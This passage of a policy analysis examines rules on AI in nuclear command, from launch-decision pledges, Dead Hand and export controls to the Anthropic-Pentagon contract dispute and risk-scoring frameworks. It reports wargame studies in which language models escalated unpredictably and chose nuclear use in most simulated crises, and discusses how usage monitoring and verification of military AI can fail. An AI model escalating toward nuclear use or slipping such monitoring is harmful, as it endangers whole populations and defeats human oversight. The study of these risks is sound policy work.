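The extra words have the clearest effect on early warning, use (b). The narrow wording does not cover a model that labels a heat signal as a missile, because the model does not decide to launch anything. But a president with only minutes to respond depends on the attack assessment, and it is hard to define "critical" in a way that leaves it out. In practice the United States would have to change little, because its staff already confirm warnings by voice and a commander judges whether they are valid. The broad wording would, however, forbid a future system that sent the model's conclusion straight to the President.

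Whether the intelligence summary, use (c), is covered depends on what "critical" means. The word could apply only to actions the decision could not go ahead without, which would exclude a single summary among dozens. It could also apply to any action in which an error could change the decision, and a wrong summary plausibly could. None of the texts that use the word defines it.

In the earlier example of the snow-covered missile base, the President could have made a decision without the model that miscounted the launchers, so the stricter meaning does not cover its mistake. The looser meaning does cover the model, but officials would have discovered this only by tracing the mistake afterwards. To apply the looser meaning in advance, they would have to guess which of thousands of ordinary reports might affect a nuclear decision. They would probably write a list of critical systems instead,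 and that list would have the same gaps as any list of NC3 systems.

The launcher-hunting model, use (d), falls outside these wordings for a different reason. It may influence nuclear decisions, but mostly those of the leaders whose missiles it finds. The Nuclear Posture Review applies only to "decisions by the President", and the British, French and American paper only describes those countries' own policy. Neither requires a government to consider how its conventional AI will affect another country's nuclear decisions.

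Maintenance scheduling, use (e), neither informs a particular decision nor carries it out. It could affect which missiles are ready to fire and therefore which options the President has, but if that were enough to bring it under the broad wording, fuel deliveries and staff rosters would be covered too.

### One order or many

Even the narrow wording doesn't specify how many human decisions it requires. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", a plan to destroy China's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack individual targets without further approval. Software would therefore decide where most of the nuclear weapons landed after a human had decided to use them. No American nuclear delivery system can do this today, but Vaddi can imagine future officials seeing benefits in it.

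McGuire insists on human control only for the initial decision. Once nuclear weapons are in flight, he expects governments to delegate many choices, perhaps some to AI. He would still accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because he suspects their military value would be small compared with the value of a clear prohibition. The United States has raised similar concerns about Poseidon, Russia's uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle.

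The Nuclear Posture Review covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it would also keep a human involved in stopping a war. The US-Chinese statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. This difference could matter if two governments agreed on a ceasefire while autonomous weapons were still searching for targets.

### The case for stopping at the decision

People can understand the narrow rule without knowing about NC3, and officials can apply it without classifying thousands of systems. Governments that adopt it give up something hardly anyone wants. These advantages help explain why it has found support in Washington, Beijing and New Delhi.

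Human control of the launch decision also addresses the worst failure, a false alarm that triggers an automatic launch. A person who receives a false alarm can still doubt it, as Petrov did in 1983. Some evidence suggests that current kinds of AI would also choose badly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Those results may reflect the games as much as the models, since people who design wargames sometimes want nuclear use to happen so that they can study what follows. McGuire expects that better models may behave differently, but the study gives no reason to trust a language model with the choice.

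Vaddi considers nuclear use a political decision, in which a president has to weigh the reactions of allies, voters and the enemy's population, and draw on personal judgement and experience. If the decision were only a calculation about targets, he says, governments could have given it to computers long ago. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how good the models become.

### The case that it leaves out too much

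Critics object that a president can obey the narrow rule and still start a war because of a machine's mistake. Shanahan finds the US-Chinese statement encouraging but says the consensus around it "overshadows a more complex and less understood challenge". AI may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. The AI Frontiers commentary similarly criticizes researchers and policymakers for fixating on AI launching weapons and neglecting more realistic threats.

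AI can affect a launch decision by changing which options the president sees. Vaddi suggests that AI could help a president during a nuclear war by identifying the least important targets and those that other weapons have already destroyed. Suppose the software wrongly predicts that a limited strike would fail and drops it from the list of options. The president then chooses among the three larger strikes that remain. A human still makes the decision, but without an option they might have preferred.

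Critics can also cite McGuire's story about 2021. If Pentagon officials could not see why anyone would hand the launch decision to AI, a promise not to do so did not change their plans. The usual reply is that the promise may still be useful later, when someone does have a reason, so it matters whether such reasons exist.

I think the critics are right about where AI is most likely to affect a nuclear decision, but their argument is not a reason to abandon the narrow rule.

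 A government can adopt it now and add rules on warning and intelligence later.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had a reason to automate nuclear retaliation during the Cold War. It built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that it could strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders. The system may still be active in some form.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If it had no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

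McGuire thinks Moscow built the system because it did not trust its own people to use the weapons. He says the United States needs one less because its military is more professional and it can be confident that its officers would carry out a president's order. But two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States needed a dead hand of its own because faster and stealthier weapons could disable US command before a president had time to respond.

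Under the narrow wording, the Soviet Union could have said that humans controlled Perimeter's launch decision, because the official in the bunker still had to make it. The broad wording would cover more, because the machine's output about the explosion and the leaders' deaths was critical to informing that official.

The narrow wording also does not specify when the human has to decide. The owner of a fully automatic version could claim that a human made the decision on the day the system was switched on, perhaps months before it fired. Section 1638 deals with this better because it calls for human action when the decision is carried out.

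### Would automation make threats more effective?

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. That risk would not stop a computer from launching unless somebody had programmed it to take the risk into account. A leader could therefore make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window.

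Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

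| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher: 20% strongly opposed intervention, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
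| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference, about 39% either way | Higher: support for intervention fell by about nine points |

The second survey was a harder test because the researchers removed a sentence telling people outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, in case it had exaggerated the effect in the first survey. The politicians' answers are the most puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters.

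Automation also has drawbacks for the country making the threat. In the first survey, it raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, although the politicians saw no such difference. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, compared automated threats with vague ones that did not mention nuclear weapons. The automated threats made the public feel more threatened, raised support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. Automation had no significant effect on these attitudes when compared with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control. The backlash therefore seems to come mainly from threatening nuclear use at all.

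These experiments measure how the target of a threat might react, not whether a leader would choose to automate. They involve one country and one scenario, and the politicians saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The intelligence confirmation also removed a serious doubt, because in a real crisis NATO might suspect that Putin was bluffing about the machine.

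A rough calculation shows why a leader might still refuse. Suppose, generously, that the nine-point change among politicians meant that NATO would stay out of nine more crises in every 100. Suppose also that the automated system mistook something harmless for a NATO attack in one crisis in 100, a figure invented for the example. Automation would be worthwhile only if

0.09 × the value of winning > 0.01 × the cost of nuclear war.

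Winning would have to be worth more than a ninth as much as avoiding a nuclear war, which is absurd for almost any territorial prize. But if the leader believed the error rate was one in 10,000, the required value would fall to one nine-hundredth. The temptation depends heavily on how much a leader trusts the software, and an overconfident leader could easily get this wrong.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say that most leaders are unlikely to take this step. They expect the temptation to be greatest for a country that fears an attack on its leadership or is losing a conventional war. They add that AI could increase that temptation by making conventional wars faster.

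A government that automates its weapons to frighten rivals has to tell them, so they would learn without inspections that it had broken a pledge of human control. A system built only for retaliation need not be announced. The Soviet Union never publicly announced Perimeter, and a pledge of human control would not have helped outsiders find it.

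## Controls on the models, chips and contracts that all military uses share, from 2022

A government can keep an automated launch system secret, but it needs chips and software to build one, and few companies make the most advanced kinds. Regulators can therefore try to control what military AI systems share: computing chips, trained models, the data behind them and the terms on which suppliers sell them. The United States has applied such controls to AI chips since October 2022, and China proposed a broader set in October 2026. Both use methods that governments first developed for exports of nuclear equipment and conventional arms.

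### How export lists draw lines

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which governments set up after India's 1974 nuclear test, coordinates controls on exports that could help a country build nuclear weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Each publishes lists of controlled items that its members apply through their own laws.

The simplest entries set a technical threshold. The nuclear group lists maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in uranium centrifuges and rocket casings, if it can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals. A laboratory can measure the steel's strength without knowing why the buyer wants it.

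Other entries depend on what the maker designed a part to do. They cover parts "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work or, in Wassenaar's wording, "specially designed" for a listed purpose. The power supplies that drive centrifuge motors are controlled both by purpose and by performance. One designed for centrifuges belongs on the nuclear-only list. An ordinary industrial model belongs on the dual-use list if its output reaches 600 hertz and it meets a few other performance thresholds.

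End-use and end-user rules can require a licence for almost any product if the exporter knows that it will serve a forbidden purpose or go to a forbidden customer. China has combined these rules with a list of controlled products. According to Geopolitechs, it put temporary controls on some consumer drones and banned the export of any civilian drone for military purposes.

American regulations have separate clauses for nuclear and military end uses, but these do not draw the boundary that a rule on nuclear AI needs. The nuclear clause covers the design, manufacture, testing and maintenance of nuclear explosives, along with some work on nuclear fuel, but not the command of existing weapons. Software that summarises intelligence for a foreign country's nuclear planners would more naturally fall under the military clause, as would software for its tank brigades.

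### American rules on chips and models

The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched its restricted A100 in processing but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange threshold and tightened the performance threshold. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limit. Thresholds make it easy to check whether a chip is restricted, but manufacturers also know exactly what they may sell.

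In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with a rule that required a licence to export advanced chips to any country but gave some countries easier treatment (Caixin Global, 2025). The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

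The department keeps adjusting the remaining chip controls. In January 2026 it began to consider some sales of fairly advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. By June it had also issued guidance on chips that Chinese companies buy through foreign subsidiaries. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* reports that the guidance applies to future purchases and lets existing data centres keep operating.

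None of these thresholds separates nuclear from conventional use. The same chip can help simulate a warhead or plan tanker flights. When the department introduced the controls, it cited both weapons of mass destruction and faster military decision-making as reasons for them.

Thresholds for large models also leave out some of the software that matters most to nuclear stability, because it can be small. Suppose a military laboratory trains an image-recognition model with 300 million parameters, another word for weights, on 100 million photographs, each divided into 256 patches. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter for each patch:

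6 × 300 million × 100 million × 256 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The 2025 rule set its threshold for model weights at 10²⁶ operations, about two million times higher. A single AI chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the smaller training run in about 32 hours, so a shortage of chips would not prevent it either. A threshold this high would probably miss the launcher-hunting model, use (d), and the classifier for early-warning signals, use (b). It would cover the largest language models, whether they summarise intelligence for nuclear planners or write routine office memos.

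### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters would need a licence for a large model's weights, source code and other core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or reached a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten.

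The parameter count matters most for now, because four released Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters by 20 October, while none had reached the training threshold. ChinaTalk points out that developers could avoid the parameter limit by making a model slightly smaller. The top-ten test is harder to evade but vague, because rankings differ and the draft names no ranking body.

The draft also restricts exports of models based on their training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says that the licence rule applies to models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, adds that China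 would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Photographs of missile bases would presumably qualify, but so would much material unrelated to nuclear weapons.

The clause on agents comes closest to a military boundary. According to KSL, China would ban exports of agents designed for highly sensitive environments "such as national defense and critical information infrastructure". The clause uses the old "specially designed" technique, treating defence as one category and grouping it with power grids and similar systems. It would not cover a general-purpose agent that a foreign army bought and then adapted.

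China's commerce ministry says its proposed AI export controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It gives the example of AI that writes malicious code, which could help someone attack defence systems or infrastructure. But Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Any armed force could therefore keep using a Chinese model whose weights it had already downloaded.

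One part of the plan, which took effect at once, requires exporters of the listed technologies to register first, on a form that asks for the user and the end use. This could give Beijing a record of how foreign buyers say they will use the technologies. But a buyer could truthfully write "military intelligence" without mentioning that nuclear planners read the reports.

Export controls have a more basic limit because they restrict only foreigners. American chip rules do not stop the Pentagon from installing any chip in a nuclear command centre, and the Chinese draft would not restrict China's own missile force. Export controls can at most slow a rival's military AI as a whole.

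### What suppliers' contracts say

A supplier's contract can restrict the armed forces of the supplier's own country, which export law does not. The largest AI companies have loosened their military restrictions in recent years. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use from its public policy, and in 2025 Google withdrew a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic still forbid customers from using their models to develop nuclear weapons, but that rule is aimed at people trying to build a bomb and has little to do with officers who command an existing arsenal.

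Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Using a language model to summarise intelligence for nuclear planners, use (c), violates neither prohibition.

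OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gives the central wording of the company's contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take over "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities.

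The published wording does not mention nuclear weapons, but the last clause should cover a launch decision because Pentagon policy requires a human to make it. That protection might not last if the policy changes. OpenAI says its contract preserves today's standards on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if the government later changes them, but it does not say the same about policy on nuclear use. Early warning and intelligence work remain permitted as long as a person makes the final decision.

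On 2 March, OpenAI also added an end-user rule that bars defence intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using its services without a new agreement. A similar clause could name US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, and would be much easier to write than a definition of nuclear AI. It would stop the command's own planners from using the model, but an analyst elsewhere could still use it and send them the result.

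### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's terms began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's Claude models on GenAI.mil and asked to use them for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon made the same demand of three other leading companies, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

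*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave Anthropic's reasons. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that current models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations.

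Nuclear weapons entered the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic through a hypothetical question about missile defence, but accounts differ on the date and the type of missile. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, wrote that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked in early December 2025 whether Anthropic would refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, placed the exchange in January and described an intercontinental ballistic missile in a nuclear strike.

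A defence official told the Post that Amodei's answer amounted to telling the Pentagon to call the company and work it out. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception. Anthropic called the official's account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also denies that the company ever asked for an approval role in military operations.

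Michael later said on a podcast, according to The Republic, that Anthropic had offered one exception for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Both sides therefore say that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence, but they disagree about whether the Pentagon would have had to ask the company during an attack. Michael's objection would apply equally to a list of permitted uses of nuclear AI.

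Nuclear use therefore came up in the dispute only as a test case. Neither of Anthropic's two conditions was about ordering a nuclear strike, which is a different act from shooting down an incoming missile.

After President Trump ordered the government in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, paused work that used the company's models. The agency does not run nuclear command, so the pause does not show that Claude had any role in it.

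Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to deal with sabotage. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case.

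The appeals judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and authorised. A company that trained a model to refuse nuclear targeting might face the same objection, even if it announced the restriction. The Pentagon can also choose another supplier. By March, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms, according to Michael.

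Under those terms, the law sets the boundary. American law currently contains little about AI in nuclear command, so the contracts add little. But if Congress enacted the Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions, the ban would apply to these contracts without renegotiation.

### What anyone could check

Anthropic could not have enforced a nuclear clause by watching how the Pentagon used its models. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot see the military's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring program on the government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything.

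OpenAI says it can verify compliance independently. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and assigns staff with security clearances. These measures should make it easier to catch a user who asks the model to control a drone. It is harder to tell whether a request to summarise reports on Russian submarines is for nuclear planning, because the captain of a frigate may send the same request.

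A rival government would have far less access than a supplier. It could ask for several kinds of evidence, each of which would expose something:

| Evidence | What it could establish | What the state would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | The chip is roughly where the owner says | Where it keeps its military computers |
| Chip activity | How much computing takes place, and perhaps whether it is training a model | The scale of its military AI |
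| Model identity | The declared model is the one running | Which models it uses and when it replaces them |
| Usage logs | Who asked for what, and who received the answer | Intelligence questions, war plans and staff |

Checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message to which only that chip can reply correctly, and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. The check might reveal that someone has smuggled the chip to another continent. It would not distinguish a nuclear headquarters from a neighbouring payroll office, and a chip on an isolated military network could not reply at all.

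Secure hardware could establish which model is running by computing a hash of its weights and signing a statement that this file is in use. The court record suggests this is feasible for some systems, because a delivered Claude model stays the same until a new one replaces it. The other government would still have to trust the hardware. A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust an American chip in an American data centre, and an American inspector would have the same problem in China.

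The logs would expose the most, but a state could limit this by keeping them and giving its rival only a hash of each day's log. After a serious incident, it could show its rival one day's entries and prove that nobody had altered them. The rival would still have to trust that the log was complete and that the state had no second system without a log.

A domestic inspector with the right clearances could read everything, so logs are much more useful for a rule that a government imposes on itself than for a treaty.

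### Can anyone separate the uses?

Some writers doubt that any boundary is possible, because the same AI serves civilian and military purposes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that every condition that helped governments control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is less favourable for AI. The obstacles it lists include "dual-use inseparability" and the impossibility of verification. As evidence, it cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. Those figures show how strongly war encourages armies to adopt a useful technology, but not that its uses are impossible to tell apart.

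Fujimoto and Benz reply that decades of chemical, biological and nuclear controls are a precedent for distinguishing permitted from prohibited uses of one technology. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory may make thiodiglycol for ink even though it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The types and quantities of chemicals must fit a permitted purpose, and inspectors can check a company's declarations against its plant. Nuclear inspectors can likewise measure whether a centrifuge plant is enriching uranium to about 4% for a power station or 90% for a bomb.

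These examples show that a rule can separate two uses of the same thing. They are less helpful for enforcement, because a model has no measurable equivalent of enrichment and is not used up when it runs.

Submarine fuel is a closer parallel, because both the permitted and the forbidden use are military. A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons may power a submarine with uranium, and the standard safeguards agreement lets it withdraw that uranium from normal inspection. Its navy will want to keep the reactor's design secret, much as an intelligence service wants to protect its queries. But inspectors can still account for how much uranium enters the programme and how much eventually comes back. Australia and Brazil have needed long negotiations with the International Atomic Energy Agency over how to do this, even though uranium, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied or sent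 over a network.

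## Sorting AI uses by function and risk, from 2023

Export lists and supplier contracts take little account of what an AI system does after it is installed. In 2023, researchers at several think tanks began proposing to sort systems by function and by how much harm a failure could cause, regardless of which force owns them. A missile-warning classifier would then face stricter rules than a payroll program, even if both ran on the same model. An army's image-recognition software could also face stricter rules than the missile force's maintenance software.

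### Functions and levels of risk

In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) divided AI in nuclear command into four functions: detecting signals, supporting decisions, identifying targets and passing orders to the weapons. They offered governments a range of voluntary steps, from a public statement by one official to a multilateral agreement limiting AI in nuclear command, but attached no bans to the four functions.

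The researchers held interviews, workshops and a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through decisions in an invented crisis. The players advised the leader of one of four fictional countries while the organisers gradually added AI to that country's nuclear command. The AI first appeared in separate systems, then merged their data, then supported decisions and finally helped to choose targets. Players had few objections to an imaginary program for reducing casualties, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was far more controversial.

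One technical expert pointed out that the same algorithm can be safe or dangerous depending on how people treat its output. A mistake in a suggested attack may only waste time if people treat the suggestion as an idea to check, but it becomes part of the decision if they take it as a verified finding. Wehsener and colleagues left open whether rules should apply to technologies or to uses.

Alice Saltini's 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, sorts AI uses by both function and risk. Saltini first rates the technology by how well people can understand a model's reasoning, how many tasks it can handle, how well it performs and how much it improves with more data and computing power. She also considers how often it produces made-up information, how easily an attacker could tamper with it and how well people can control it. Greater capability can raise the rating, because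 the most capable models have also been hard to understand.

She then rates the job the model does, using four levels of impact:

- Low: monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths and training staff.
- Moderate: analysing sensor data, cyber defence and logistics.
- High: suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting preparations for a launch and identifying targets.
- Very high: autonomous retaliation.

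A separate rating covers autonomy, ranging from software that automates a single task, through systems that leave crucial decisions to people, to systems that act alone.

Saltini wanted China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to turn these ratings into a scoring system. The five states would stop installing the riskiest models, above all large language models, in the most sensitive parts of nuclear command until researchers could fully interpret them and had solved their other technical problems. Less risky models could stay, as long as humans kept control of nuclear decisions. She left the states to set and apply the scores.

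The 2023 levels covered only nuclear command. A later policy brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025), added neighbouring systems, such as intelligence platforms and conventional forces, because their errors could spread to nuclear command. Saltini also gave more weight to backups and set a general test that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences.

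### Two assessors and five uses

Suppose two officials apply Saltini's levels of impact to the five example uses. Both are competent and have read her work, but one is more lenient.

| Use | Lenient assessor | Strict assessor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Software that authorises a launch | Very high | Very high |
| (b) A model that classifies early-warning signals | Moderate: it analyses sensor data | High: leaders may have minutes to act on a wrong label |
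| (c) A language model that summarises intelligence for nuclear planners | Moderate: it condenses what analysts have written | High: it shapes the options planners propose |
| (d) Image recognition that finds mobile missile launchers for conventional strikes | Not rated: it is outside nuclear command | High: it identifies targets |
| (e) Maintenance scheduling for missile forces | Low: it monitors the health of equipment | Moderate: it is logistics |

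Both officials can quote Saltini on early warning, use (b). In her 2023 list she rated sensor analysis as moderate risk, but in her 2025 brief she warned that an opaque vision model in an early-warning system would be very risky without verification and backup. The officials might agree if they knew whether a second sensor, with its own software, would catch a mistake.

For the intelligence summary, use (c), the remaining ratings widen the gap. Saltini gives no formula, so suppose their ministry scores technology from 1 to 3, impact from 1 to 4 and autonomy from 1 to 3. It multiplies the three scores and bars anything that reaches 12. Both officials give a language model 3 for technology. The lenient one gives it 2 for impact and 1 for autonomy, because planners can still read the original reports:

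3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the ministry allows it.

The strict one expects busy planners to read only the summary and gives it 3 for impact and 2 for autonomy:

3 × 3 × 2 = 18, so the ministry bars it.

They agree about the software but not about how planners will behave, and they might also disagree about whether a model is transparent. In the 2023 exercise, Wehsener and colleagues found that technical researchers used "explainable" for methods that reveal how a model works, while policymakers often meant that an expert could describe the model's reasoning to them.

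A formula can give a misleading score even when assessors agree. An automatic launch system built from simple, readable rules would score only 1 × 4 × 3 = 12, less than the strict official's score for the summary tool. A government would therefore need to ban use (a) separately, whatever its score.

Saltini's levels mainly measure the harm a system could do by failing, but the launcher-hunting model, use (d), threatens stability most when it works, because a rival then fears for its missiles. Better testing would lower the model's risk score and might make the rival more afraid. SIPRI avoided this problem in its June 2025 study of escalation by examining decision support separately from autonomous systems that could be used for counterforce.

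### Bans, standards and the people who would set them

The *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) is a scheme that does not use scores. It grew out of three years of talks among experts from the same five nuclear powers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, wrote it with Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai.

The framework would ban certain hostile acts, such as poisoning the data used to train a rival's models or launching cyberattacks on its nuclear command. It would also ban AI that might start a pre-emptive strike in response to a predicted attack. AI could still support decisions, but humans would have to assess its output. Officers would need another source to compare with any AI used to help detect threats. Engineers would keep launch command physically disconnected from early warning and decision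 support.

These rules leave assessors less to dispute because they ban use (a), attach a condition to use (b), and allow use (c) under human judgement. They hardly restrict use (d) unless the software can start a strike by itself. Each government would voluntarily audit its own systems, and an international agency might later recommend common tests. The Future of Life Institute concedes that demanding transparency about such secret algorithms may be "utopian".

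In October 2025 Su and colleagues suggested that national regulators classify AI uses and set stricter standards for AI in nuclear and nuclear-related weapon systems, following the approach of the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans a few uses, places duties on the providers of high-risk systems and leaves most other software alone. It exempts military systems, so defence regulators would have to write their own categories.

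They also proposed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They wrote that it might have to cover every dual-capable platform, because a state could otherwise call its autonomous nuclear bomber conventional. The INF Treaty dealt with missiles in the same way, and the drawback would be similar, since armed forces would lose autonomous versions of aircraft and missiles that they want for conventional war. Su and colleagues doubt that states would accept blanket bans on useful capabilities, and instead suggest rules of conduct like those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

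### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

These categories don't specify how safe a system has to be. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) bases its answer on the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators used to prescribe safety features, but after a major study in 1975 they increasingly estimated how likely an accident was. By 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

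The regulators explain this approach with the example of a skydiver. A rule can require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan would similarly let each government choose its own mix of people, AI and older software, as long as the risk of an accidental nuclear launch stayed below a set figure, such as one in 10 million per year.

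To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, which follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI model invents a missile attack once a year. The other sensors fail to correct it in one case in 100, warning officers miss it in one of every 100 cases that remain, and leaders then order a launch in one case in 1,000. With these invented figures, the yearly risk is

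1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million.

If officers trusted the model more and missed one error in 20, the risk would rise to one in two million, even though the model had not changed.

This approach has a large advantage for a rule on nuclear AI because the ceiling applies to the whole path to a launch, so nobody has to decide whether a particular system is nuclear or conventional. It covers an image-recognition model if the model's mistakes can lead to a launch. Analysts would still have to find the path. The ceiling also covers only a state's own accidental launches, so it would not limit a model used to find a rival's launchers, even if that model frightened the rival into a deliberate strike.

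The figures are the weak point. Reactor engineers have records of thousands of pumps and valves that failed, while nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident. A standard statistical rule says that if something has not happened in *n* years, one can be 95% confident only that its yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. For 80 years without an accidental launch, that gives

3 ÷ 80 = 0.0375, or about one in 27 per year.

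The historical record alone is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too weak to confirm a risk of one in 10 million. The rest of the evidence would have to come from tests of individual components and guesses about how people would behave. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but argue that trying would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

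They also criticise fixed rules that exclude certain types of advanced AI, such as the moratorium Saltini proposed the previous year. The two positions are compatible if the moratorium lasts only until someone can estimate the risk, which could take a long time given the state of the evidence.

### Language models in simulated crises

Decision support is the hardest function to classify, because a person makes the choice but the software influences it. Researchers have separately studied what language models choose in a crisis and how readily people follow a machine's advice.

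Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test of the models in 2024. They used Claude 2, Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 without its usual safety training. In each game, copies of one model governed eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, although they seldom used nuclear weapons. Saltini recounts that one model's explanation for its move towards nuclear war was "I just want to have peace in the world". She adds that the researchers tested the models as supplied, and that developers could probably train them to behave differently by default.

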